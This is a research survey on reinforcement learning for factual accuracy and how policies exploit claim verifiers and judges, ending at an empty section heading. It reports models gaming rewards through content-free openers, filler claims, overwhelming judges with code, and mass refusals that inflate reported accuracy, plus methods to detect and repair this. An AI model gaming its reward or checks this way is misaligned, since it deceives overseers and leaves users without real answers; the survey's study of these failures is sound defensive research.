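Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct awarded the relevance bonus during training and a different model, GPT-4o, judged the final answers, so the higher win rate probably doesn't just reflect one model's preferences. However, no people rated the answers.

The loss of quality does not seem to depend on online training either. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also trained a version with DPO, using pairs of answers that differed in precision but were similar in length. The DPO version reached a precision of 67.8%, almost the same as the version trained online with the relevance term, but its win rate was only 37.8%.

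### Safe generalities

Chen, Asai and colleagues compared their contradiction-based reward, Binary RAR, with a VeriScore reward on two Qwen3 models. For both rewards, the verifier was Qwen3-32B, which checked answers against stored web pages. After training, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini measured the models' errors. In the AlpacaEval and ArenaHard tests, a language model judges the quality of answers to general requests.

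| Model and reward | Errors in long answers | Errors in short answers | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, VeriScore | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 | 11.7 |
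| Qwen3-4B, Binary RAR | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 | 12.5 |

VeriScore and Binary RAR both greatly reduced errors in long answers. VeriScore also lowered the 8B model's AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points, while Binary RAR barely lowered it. On the 4B model, VeriScore lowered the score by only 3.3 points, so the size of the drop varies a lot between models.

Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the model trained with VeriScore had drifted towards superficial, high-level text. VeriScore counts a trivially true statement as much as an informative one, so a model that isn't sure when the Hallam Skerry lighthouse opened can get reward by writing that lighthouses help ships to navigate. Binary RAR gives no more reward for that statement than for leaving the date out.

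The comparison may be unfair to VeriScore. A relevance term prevented the loss of quality for Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, but the description of this baseline doesn't mention one. The researchers who made the comparison also had a rule to stop training once a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general ability. The VeriScore model they report had lost 23% on AlpacaEval, but because of the rule, nobody saw what longer training would have done to any of these models.

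Their reward for the share of uncontradicted claims had led to padding, and two other variants between the two designs had weaknesses of their own:

- **A VeriScore reward that pays 1 above a score of 0.5 and 0 below it.** It remained sensitive to the style of the answer, and quality fell.
- **A rating from 0 to 10.** The verifier was the same model that gives Binary RAR's verdicts, but the policy learned to write in the styles that it rated highly.

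The rating shows that Qwen3-32B's stylistic bias was exploitable when style could change the reward by degrees. With a yes-or-no verdict, style matters only if it flips the verdict. This does not show that false claims passed, since a policy can adopt the style a judge rewards and still write true sentences.

Using a general judge of quality doesn't solve the problem either. When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with only such a judge as the reward, errors in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10.

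### Saying less, or refusing

Binary RAR has a different weakness, which is that it favors short answers, because a single contradiction loses the whole reward. If each claim has an independent 10% chance of being contradicted, an answer with ten claims earns the reward 35% of the time, and one with three claims earns it 73% of the time.

The KL penalty has to limit this. At β = 0.001, the policy learned to write very short, uninformative answers, which had few errors but did worse on AlpacaEval. At β = 0.003, its answers stayed informative. The main run on the 8B model used 0.001 without this problem, so the comparison was probably on the 4B model. The right setting therefore seems to depend on the model, and a designer can't find it by watching the reward, because the short answers raise the reward too.

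Saying less isn't always evasion. Chen, Asai and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and allowed it to answer "I don't know". These figures are calculated from the published rates:

| PopQA answers | Before training | After Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 18% |
| Wrong | 71% | 27% |
| "I don't know" | 8% | 55% |

The model gave about two fewer correct answers per hundred questions and 44 fewer wrong ones. Most users would probably welcome this change. When the researchers made the model answer every question, its accuracy was about the same as before (20.6%, against 20.2%), so it hadn't forgotten anything.

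Amatya and colleagues found a less welcome result when they studied KnowRL, a method that gives 2 points for a correct short answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. (It also uses FActScore to check the reasoning behind wrong answers.) If the policy is right with probability *p*, answering scores 3*p* − 1 on average, so refusing scores higher whenever *p* is below two thirds.

In four of their runs, the policy refused 97% to 100% of questions by the last fifth of training. Those runs either skipped the method's initial supervised stage or used the higher learning rate from its published code. A run that followed the paper's description refused only 0.2%. The basic reward was the same in all of these runs, so the difference came from the rest of the training setup.

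They also tested the model that KnowRL's developers released, on 500 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers:

| | Starting model | Released KnowRL model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct answers | 9 | 2 |
| Reported accuracy, which leaves out refusals | 2.0% | 5.7% |

Accuracy, as the method measures it, nearly tripled while the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. This could happen without any verifier mistakes because the designers rewarded refusals generously, and the policy learned to refuse.

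### When other researchers repeated the training

*Only Say What You Know* used both rewards as baselines for its own method and found much smaller benefits. The table gives VeriScores, which combine precision and recall.

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
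| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two smaller Qwen models hardly changed. Llama-3.1-8B improved by more than six points, nearly all of it from recall, which rose from 67.7 to about 81 while precision stayed at about 63%. On Factory, a set of difficult questions, the model learned to make more claims but got a smaller share of them right. With either reward, its recall rose by more than 20 points and its precision fell from 58.9% to about 50%.

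This conflicts with the earlier results. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report a 23-point gain in precision for a model from the same family. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that Binary RAR cut the error rate in Qwen3-8B's biographies from 76.2% to 45.8%, but in *Only Say What You Know* the rate rose from 69.3% to 70.4%. The reason isn't clear, though the groups used different judges to score the finished models, and researchers may tune a baseline less carefully than their own method.

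In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five ways to train models for factuality. FLAME and FactAlign train on answers that a verifier has scored in advance. KnowRL, FAITH and the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues train online. FAITH also adds to each prompt an estimate of what the model knows. The researchers first tried each method in its original setup, then applied all five to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored the results in the same way. They used a biography test with 490 prompts and TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions about common misconceptions.

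| Method | Claims per biography | Precision | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.6 | 35.1% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 40.3% |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | 25.4 | 34.2% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 17.0% |

No method significantly beat the untrained model on the standard scores. Two significant gains appeared after the researchers removed irrelevant claims. The method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues raised the combined score for biographies from 0.325 to 0.342, but this gain was no longer significant when the researchers expected 23 supported claims from a full answer instead of 20. The other gain, in FAITH's precision, is an artefact of very short answers. FAITH's answers to biography requests averaged three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. They became this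 short during supervised training on short answers, before any reward was involved.

The supervised stage is also why the method from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues scores low on TruthfulQA. Accuracy had already fallen to 23.6% before reinforcement learning began.

Filler claims appeared in 36% of this method's biographies, and Amatya and colleagues show that the reward rose with the number of filler claims. But the untrained model also pads its answers, and the other methods that write long answers had filler claims in up to 46% of biographies. Training therefore rewarded a habit the model already had, but these results don't show that it made the habit worse. The 36% figure may also be too high, because human reviewers often disagreed when the software labelled a claim irrelevant.

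The reproduction doesn't show whether the original method works. It ran for 400 training steps, about 11% of the published number, and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Each method had one training run on the common model. The average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. In a first run, which left out the relevance term, precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general questions, compared with published gains of 21.2 and 19.5. These gains are roughly a tenth of the published ones after about a tenth of the training, which one might see if the method works and the run was too short.

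Two results from the original setups are more informative. At 70 billion parameters, FLAME's gain in accuracy held up, but the claim that it preserves helpfulness did not. GPT-4 Turbo preferred FLAME's answers to those of a standard model only 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. The released FactAlign model did better, making 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than its starting model, with almost the same total number of claims. A verifier's scores can therefore improve a model's accuracy without making it write less, at least when the scoring takes place before training.

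### Outputs with no content

The most complete failures come from judges that compare an output with a reference answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the judge, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The policy's outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its distance from the starting model rose sharply. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only phrases that introduce a solution. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94% of the outputs ended up as the same empty opener.

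Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten responses with no content. Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 66.8% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 accepted only 12.6%, so larger models are not necessarily harder to fool. On ordinary answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so a test on those answers alone would have made it look like a reliable reward.

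Another experiment in the survey by Gupta and Joshi trained a policy on mathematics problems against a yes-or-no judge, using ten random seeds. Five runs collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs that became fixed within about 170 steps. Whether the policy found the weakness during training seems to have depended on chance. This is a reason for caution about claim verifiers too, because one successful run doesn't show that the next will succeed.

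An agent can fool a judge by writing too much as well as too little. Gaia2 is a benchmark from Meta in which AI agents carry out tasks in simulated apps, and a language model judges parts of their work. During early training runs, an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its messages. The code overwhelmed the judge, which accepted work that should have failed.

Most of these judges had a reference answer and no retrieved evidence, so their failures don't carry over directly to claim verifiers. A support-based reward gives an empty output 0 because there are no claims to support. An empty opener could earn something only if the claim extractor invented a claim for it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also deduct a point for outputs in the wrong format. A contradiction-based reward is easier to exploit, since an empty output contradicts nothing and earns 1 even if the judge makes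 no error. An empty output is the extreme case of the short answers that Binary RAR produced under a weak KL penalty. Either kind of reward could have the problem found in Gaia2 if its judge reads long or complicated responses whole.

### False claims that pass

The nearest evidence for false claims comes from medicine. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a language model judge graded a policy's answers against rubrics, and a panel of stronger models checked the grades. With a weak judge, 39% of the newly credited criteria had been wrongly credited early in training, and 65% later. A strong judge showed no such trend. Even so, other judges that didn't use the rubrics preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

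Nobody has reported a similar trend for a verifier that retrieves evidence, and there are some signs that models don't improve their scores entirely by fooling such a verifier. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained with Qwen3-32B as the verifier but measured errors with GPT-4.1 mini and a different selection of passages. If the policy had only learned to write errors that Qwen misses, the measured error rate shouldn't have fallen by 24 points. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also used a different judging model for their final evaluation.

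Changing the judge doesn't expose every false claim, because both judges may rely on the same mistaken web page or share other weaknesses. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have adapted to the quirks of the VeriScore procedure during training, and they had no human checks because of the cost. Human reviewers in the reproduction confirmed nearly all the claims VeriScore accepted, but the policy trained online with a VeriScore reward had barely changed during its short run. A convincing test would have people check accepted claims from before and after a long run.

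The policies in these online claim-checking runs were also small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and Gupta and Joshi note that policies in the wider literature rarely exceed 32 billion. Larger models might find weaknesses that these missed. *Baichuan-M3* documents its reward in detail, but outsiders can judge the risk in the leading proprietary models only if the companies publish which rewards they used and what the models learned from them.

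## How can exploitation be detected when the verifier's score keeps rising?

A training score can rise because the policy states more true claims or because it gets more false ones accepted. Suppose half of a policy's claims are false, and the verifier accepts 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it accepts 450 true ones and 25 false ones, so the score, which is the share of claims accepted, is 47.5%, and about 5% of the accepted claims are false. The table shows two ways training could then raise the score to 65%.

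| | Claims that are true | False claims that pass | Score | Accepted claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 5% | 47.5% | 5% |
| The policy learns wording that passes | 50% | 40% | 65% | 31% |
| The policy becomes more accurate | 71% | 5% | 65% | 2% |

The reward curve could look identical in the last two cases. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that this problem is general. Two worlds could have the same policy and the same verifier, but with every accepted answer correct in one and some wrong in the other. Training depends only on the verdicts, so it runs the same way in both worlds and leaves the same records. An alarm based on those records would go off equally often in each, even if the records included more data, such as the policy's probabilities or gradients.

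They also trained a small model to replace digits in a sequence, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. By the end of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had taught the model beforehand to copy the hint in some of its answers, so the result shows how far the acceptance rate can exceed accuracy, but not how often this happens.

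To detect exploitation, researchers therefore need information that the training verifier doesn't provide.

### Asking people to check accepted claims

The most direct test is to have people check the claims the verifier accepted. When Amatya and colleagues reproduced five training methods, two members of the team independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from the untrained model and 50 from each trained one. The labellers saw up to ten search results for each claim but not VeriScore's verdict. They confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections.

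VeriScore was therefore too strict more often than too lenient, and its precision scores are probably too low. This is reassuring for ordinary outputs, but it is only weak evidence about a policy that has learned to exploit the verifier, because only one of the six models had trained online with a VeriScore reward, and that model had hardly changed. The audit measured something like the 5% in the table's first row, and it can't rule out a rise to 31% after longer training.

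The audit also left out the cases where exploitation might raise a policy's reward the most. The 97% figure excludes the claims on which the annotators disagreed, which made up 22% of those both had labelled. The annotators judged only whether the search results supported a claim, so if the verifier accepted a false claim copied from a mistaken web page, the audit would count that as correct.

A small audit of accepted claims before and after a long training run can detect serious exploitation, if it uses better sources than the verifier had. By a standard calculation, checking about 35 accepted claims from each stage would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share wrongly accepted from 5% to 31%. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, the audit would need about 430 claims from each stage.

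An early audit can also go out of date because a verifier's error rate depends on which model wrote the text. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers without a reference answer. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, while stronger ones tended to make a mistake early and reason consistently from it, which made the mistake harder to spot.

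These were separate models, so the figures don't show what happens as a single policy trains. A claim verifier also has retrieved evidence, so it can catch a wrong date in a fluent answer if a retrieved page gives the right one. But Gupta and Joshi think that tests on fixed outputs may understate how often a policy in training produces errors that its verifier accepts. They say nobody has measured this directly.

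### Changing the knowledge source

When Amatya and colleagues replaced web search with Wikipedia, the untrained model and the trained models that wrote long answers all lost about twenty points of precision on biographies. The ranking also changed, with the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues scoring slightly below the untrained model on web evidence but significantly above it on Wikipedia.

The fall could mean that web search had led the verifier to accept many false claims, or that Wikipedia led it to reject many true ones. The second explanation is more likely. Web search supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia did, but Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the web-supported claims. For wrongly accepted claims to explain the whole gap, more than half of the web-supported claims would have to be false, which is less plausible than the articles leaving out many true details.

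The human audit supports this interpretation. VeriScore had rarely misread the web results in favour of a claim, so such errors can't explain a fall of that size. VeriScore also made more mistakes with Wikipedia. Where the annotators agreed, they found support in the article for 22% of the claims VeriScore had rejected and no support for 24% of those it had accepted.

The published labels don't separate claims that Wikipedia contradicts from claims it doesn't mention, so they can't be used to determine whether the verifier is accepting false claims. Counting the web-supported claims that Wikipedia contradicts would give a better sign of false accepts.

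To detect exploitation, the change during training matters more than the size of the fall. If a policy had learned to repeat popular falsehoods, its score on web evidence should rise while Wikipedia contradicts more of its claims. The model trained with web search compared more favorably with the untrained model when the source was Wikipedia. This is mild evidence against exploitation, although the model may just have written more of the kinds of facts that encyclopedias include.

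### Using a judge that took no part in training

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends scoring outputs with both the training verifier and a panel that the policy never trained against. If the policy has really improved, both scores should rise.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used such a panel in the medical run described in the previous section, where the share of wrongly credited criteria rose from 39% to 65%. Every 25 training steps, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly credited. A credit counted as wrong only if all three rejected it. Checking new credits shows what training is currently rewarding, while an average over all credits would include many that the policy earned from the start.

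They found the same pattern in science, where the share rose from 63% to 75%. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% across the two fields, with no upward trend.

The weak judge's reward kept rising until the end of training or close to it. But on HealthBench, the separate test of medical answers, the medical model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward would have meant choosing a worse model.

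The judge made nearly the same kinds of mistake throughout training. It accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things the answer didn't state, or matched the answer to the general topic instead of the exact requirement. Training mostly made these mistakes more frequent, which suggests that a careful look at the judge's early errors would have given useful warning.

The researchers also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how probable the policy made those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two usually shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak judges, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. This doesn't contradict the proof by Moya and colleagues, which rules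 out a guarantee but not a useful warning sign. A claim verifier has no rubric, so the method would need adapting.

Changing the judge also changes the scores of models that haven't exploited anything. When Amatya and colleagues regraded short answers with gpt-oss-120b instead of GPT-4o, up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA changed. The untrained model's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 46.6%, but the two large losses from training remained. The new judge should therefore score the model both before and after training, because a single score can't show whether exploitation has occurred.

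If a second judge makes the same errors as the first, it won't catch them. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to only about two independent votes. They also describe training runs in which the policy's outputs fooled the judge reserved for evaluation.

Filler claims need a separate check, because any competent judge of support will accept them. Amatya and colleagues used a language model to remove irrelevant claims:

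| Model and test | Precision before removal | Precision after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, biographies | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method, biographies | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| Untrained, general questions | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method, general questions | 62.4% | 47.1% |

The filter lowered precision for both models, so a low filtered score alone doesn't show that training caused the padding. The filter was also too strict. Where the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of its decisions to keep a claim as relevant but only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

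### Rewording the answers

If a policy earns reward through its style, some of the reward should disappear when another model rewrites the answer without changing its content. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Under Attack* (2026) with a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution rather than just the final answer. They trained a small policy on hard mathematics problems with those scores as the only reward.

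| Answers | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the verifier's score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. The other 57% wasn't real progress either, since the policy solved less than 4% of its training problems throughout. Because some exploits still work after rewording, the rewording test gives only a rough minimum for how much of the gain is spurious.

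A second run, with a reward model from the Qwen family, is an extreme example. The policy learned to write only that it would solve the problem step by step. These outputs earned a reward of 1.0 while accuracy fell to zero. Rewording them would reveal little, but anyone who read a few would notice the problem.

Running the same test before training might have given false reassurance. On ordinary solutions, rewording changed the scores from two reward models by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. One of them was a larger version of the model whose score fell by 0.169 in the later test. Training apparently led the policy to a style whose scores depended more on wording, although the difference in model size may also have contributed.

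Rewording an answer can also change the verifier's search query, so a drop in reward may come from a worse search rather than the loss of persuasive style. Researchers could separate the two by scoring the reworded answer first against the original passages and then against passages from a new search. They should also reword the untrained model's answers for comparison. In both cases they should check that every claim still means the same thing, since Cen and colleagues found that rewording often corrects or replaces the original error.

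### Testing the verifier before training

Software engineers look for bugs by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program many unusual or faulty inputs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied this to programs that check mathematics answers, code and the commands that language models send to software tools. Ray wrote one version of each checker with realistic bugs and another with stricter rules, then gave both the same inputs:

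| Checker | Wrong answers accepted by the buggy version | By the strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 83% | 0% |
| Tool commands | 87% | 0% |
| Code | 56% | 0% |

These rates show how quickly a search can find such errors, but not how common they are, because the bugs were deliberate. In 94 of 100 trials, a program that knew nothing about the buggy mathematics checker except the rewards it gave found a wrong answer that passed within two tries. It always found one within four. The search was made easier, though, by having the program choose from a fixed set of templates.

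Similar tests would be easy to write for a claim verifier. Suppose the evidence states only that the Hallam Skerry lighthouse began operating in 1874:

| Test input | Mistake it could expose |
|---|---|
| It began operating in 1871. | Overlooking a wrong number |
| It began operating on 3 May 1874. | Accepting added precision |
| A strike delayed its opening until 1874. | Accepting an invented cause |
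| An empty answer | Rewarding the absence of claims |
| The 1871 claim and ten facts about lenses | Letting filler dilute an error |

The second and third inputs would pass under a contradiction-based reward even if the judge made no mistake, so the test checks the reward rule as well as the judge. Running it with both fixed passages and live search would help locate the fault.

The test set also needs true claims in varied wording. In one of Ray's tests, a widely used validator accepted none of 80 bad tool commands, but only because it couldn't read any of them. A stricter mathematics checker avoided the false accepts of a more lenient one but could read only 76% of the inputs, while the lenient one could read 90%.

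Comparing pairs of answers can reveal biases that an overall error rate doesn't show. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs consisting of a good answer and one designed to exploit the model. Overall, the models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs. But when the other answer had been altered by removing hedges such as "probably", one model preferred the good answer only 21% of the time. Training a policy on that model's scores would reward it for sounding more certain than the facts allow.

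In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such comparisons predict what training will do. They trained a model to explain why a set of rules had allowed or blocked an AI agent's action, citing features such as the tool or the user's role. Software could calculate exactly which features mattered, so the researchers knew the true score of every explanation. Before training, they measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations.

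A verifier that checked only whether the action was allowed or blocked was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. In training, nearly every answer soon earned the full reward, so 137 of 150 steps provided no learning signal.

Another verifier checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision but didn't penalise unnecessary ones. It scored the worse explanation higher 21% of the time. During training, the score it gave reached 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Late in training, a typical explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. When an exact verifier was used for training instead, the true score rose to 0.87.

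Knowing how often a verifier prefers the worse explanation isn't enough to tell whether it is dangerous. One that randomly misread 30% of the features preferred the worse explanation 31% of the time, more often than the verifier that the policy exploited, but the random misreading only weakened learning. Arunkumar and colleagues also measured whether a verifier's scores were too high or too low on average. Together with a short trial run, these measurements predicted the type of failure. The amount of damage varied between later runs, and the policies had only about 4 billion parameters.

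In the exploited runs, the number of cited features began to stand out within the first third of training, while the number of words stayed unremarkable. This suggests tracking the number of claims in a factuality run, since answer length alone might not reveal a growing number of filler claims.

Passing these tests doesn't prove that a verifier is safe. Tiwari and colleagues used an optimiser to search for strings that would raise the Qwen reward model's scores, and the search failed. But the policy they trained against the same model found its empty sentence within 100 steps.

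### What a paper should report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting standard for training with imperfect verifiers, and Amatya and colleagues add advice for work on factuality. Applied to claim verifiers, their proposals and the evidence above suggest that a paper should include:

- **Error rates on the policy's own outputs.** People should label accepted and rejected claims from the start and end of training, and the paper should give the uncertainty.
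- **Separate counts for each verdict.** Supported, contradicted and inconclusive claims should appear alongside filler claims, refusals and the total number of claims. A single precision score can hide a change in any of them.
- **An outside score throughout training.** A different judge, preferably with a different knowledge source, should score the starting model, the best checkpoint and the final one.
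- **Results of deliberate attacks.** These should include tests that the verifier failed and true claims that it rejected.
- **Variation between repeated runs.** When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them, so some small changes in score are just noise.

Gupta and Joshi also ask researchers to release their code and the verifier's verdicts. For a claim verifier, releasing the retrieved passages is just as important, because the same search may return different pages a year later.

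## Which repairs have been tried, and what do they leave open?

When an audit shows that a policy earns reward for the wrong things, developers can change the judge, the evidence, the reward formula or the limits on training. Researchers have tried all of these, usually against one weakness at a time. Of the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, only seven tested a defence against exploitable false accepts during reinforcement learning. All seven used a fixed check, such as an answer key or a set of tests, so how well these defences would work in a verifier that searches for evidence is largely unknown.

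### Training the judge on known tricks

Zhao and colleagues tried to train away judges' habit of accepting phrases with no content. They started with 160,000 graded answers that another team had used to train a judge. They then had GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 of the questions step by step, kept only the first sentence of each answer and labelled it wrong. After fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on the combined set, they tested it on ten empty responses that were not in the training data:

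| Judge, all built on Qwen2.5-7B | Average false accepts | Worst case | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Trained on the graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Trained on the graded answers and the first sentences | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Ordinary training as a judge accounted for most of the improvement. Adding the first sentences to the training data removed most of the remaining false accepts and hardly changed the judge's agreement with people. But the test used tricks closely related to the one in the training data, and its responses were fixed rather than generated by a policy in training.

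Gupta and Joshi describe another attempt that did include training. The researchers searched for short strings that flip a judge's verdict and fine-tuned the judge on them. Over ten training runs, the average number of false accepts fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judges prevented all eight collapses that false accepts had caused on two datasets. But a new search against the retrained judges found strings that still passed 9% to 31% of the time, and a policy that trains for longer might find them too.

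For a claim verifier, the equivalent training examples would be claims that are almost right, such as one with the right name but the wrong year, or one that gives an invented cause for a real event. Each would need a true counterpart, or the verifier might learn to reject any claim that includes a year or a cause.

An easier repair is to leave the question out of the judge's prompt. When Zhao and colleagues did this, Qwen2.5-72B's false-accept rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic. On a set of open-ended questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs the question to make sense of such answers.

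### Classifiers instead of judges that write

Most language-model judges write text before or as part of their verdict, while a classifier only outputs a score for each possible verdict. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared the two on mathematics answers and found that simple tricks fooled text-writing judges much more often than classifiers, whether or not those judges had been fine-tuned as verifiers. Gupta and Joshi put the highest success rate at 77.9%.

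The researchers suggest two reasons for the classifier's advantage. A classifier writes no reasoning that a trick could derail, and it is trained only to separate right answers from wrong ones, which may teach it to ignore style. The advantage held during training. With a fine-tuned judge that writes out its reasoning, the reward diverged from true accuracy near step 450, while a policy trained against the classifier xVerify-3B didn't learn to exploit it.

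But comparing a number with a reference answer is much easier than reading evidence. When Cen and colleagues reworded false claims, they fooled the verifier built on BERT, a classifier, far more easily than the one built on the larger Gemma model. A classifier that ignores an empty opener may still miss a changed date. It also gives no reasons, so an auditor has less to examine when a verdict looks wrong.

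### Demanding the right evidence

A judge can reach the right verdict after checking only half of a claim. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, train a verifier not to do this. It searches up to three times, gives a verdict and lists the passages it relied on. Its reward is

2 × *w* × (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) + evidence overlap + 1 for correct format

The overlap is the number of passages on both the verifier's list and the human annotators' list, divided by the number on at least one of the lists. The weight *w* is 1 if the verifier found all the annotators' passages, 0.5 if it found more than half but not all, and 0 otherwise.

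Suppose the claim is that the engineer of the Hallam Skerry lighthouse also built the pier at Orrin Bay. The annotators list two passages, one for each structure, and the verifier correctly answers "supported":

| Passages the verifier lists | Reward | Reward without *w* |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 4 |
| Both and an irrelevant one | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| Only the one about the lighthouse | 1.5 | 3.5 |

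Without the weight, a verdict that is right by luck earns almost as much reward as one reached carefully. When He and colleagues removed it, the share of claims for which their Qwen model found all the evidence fell sharply after 60 training steps. With the weight, the share of claims with both the right verdict and the right evidence rose from 19.0% to 49.1% on FEVER, a set of short claims about Wikipedia subjects, and from 16.9% to 28.9% on the harder FEVEROUS.

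The method needs a fixed collection to search and annotators to list the right passages for every training claim. Such lists exist for some Wikipedia claims but not for most of the web. The weight also doesn't apply to claims whose correct verdict is "not enough information", so that verdict needs no evidence. On scientific claims, the trained verifier gave the right verdict for 90% of these, but gave the right verdict with the right evidence for only 11% of supported claims and 15% of contradicted ones. If it favours "not enough information" when evidence is hard to find, it would be too strict in a support-based reward and too lenient in a contradiction-based one. He and colleagues tested it as a fact-checker and did not use it to reward another model.

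In *RLSeek*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) study detectors that mark unsupported passages in answers based on documents. They found that wrong verdicts often came with reasoning that never quoted the source, so they trained the detector to quote a relevant passage at each step. This improved detection on two datasets with little extra reasoning.

Software can easily confirm that a quotation appears in a document, but deciding whether the quotation supports the claim still takes judgment. A quotation can also support a false claim, as when GopherCite answered that drinking Red Bull gives you wings and quoted the company's slogan as evidence.

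### Hiding the answer from the checker

A judge that reads the whole answer may become more lenient, as Niwa and colleagues found with small models. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, therefore keep the answer away from the checker. One language model plays three roles:

1. The Solver answers a question using a set of documents.
2. The Proposer turns each important number in the answer into a question that has this number as its answer.
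3. The Checker receives only these questions and the documents, and answers the questions several times. The most common reply counts.

If the Solver writes that the lighthouse began operating in 1871, the Checker is asked what year the lighthouse began operating. The Checker never sees "1871", so the Solver's year can't influence how it reads the documents. If the documents don't give the year, the Checker has to reply that it cannot answer, which counts as a mismatch. The Solver's answer earns 0 if every number matches and −1 otherwise.

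Training Llama-3.1-8B this way needed no reference answers. The model's score on FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a document fully supports an answer, rose from 57.1% to as much as 85.2%. Li, Zhang and colleagues chose the checkpoint that did best on their evaluation tests, so the gain would probably be smaller on new tests. They also didn't try a Checker that could see the answer, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from hiding the answer from it.

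The formula gives the maximum score to an answer that leads to no questions, because such an answer has no mismatches. The average number of questions fell during training, and fell faster when the Checker was trained too. Telling the Proposer to generate at least three questions mostly stopped the decline, but the method checks only numbers, so it would still miss an invented quarrel between the engineer and the harbour board.

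A question can also contain a false premise. If the Solver writes that a drunken keeper wrecked the *Marigold* in a certain year, the Proposer may ask when the keeper wrecked it. The Checker can then confirm the year without testing whether a drunken keeper was responsible. Because the same model both answers and checks, and training rewards it when the two roles agree, a misreading common to both would pass.

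### Why more judges help less than they should

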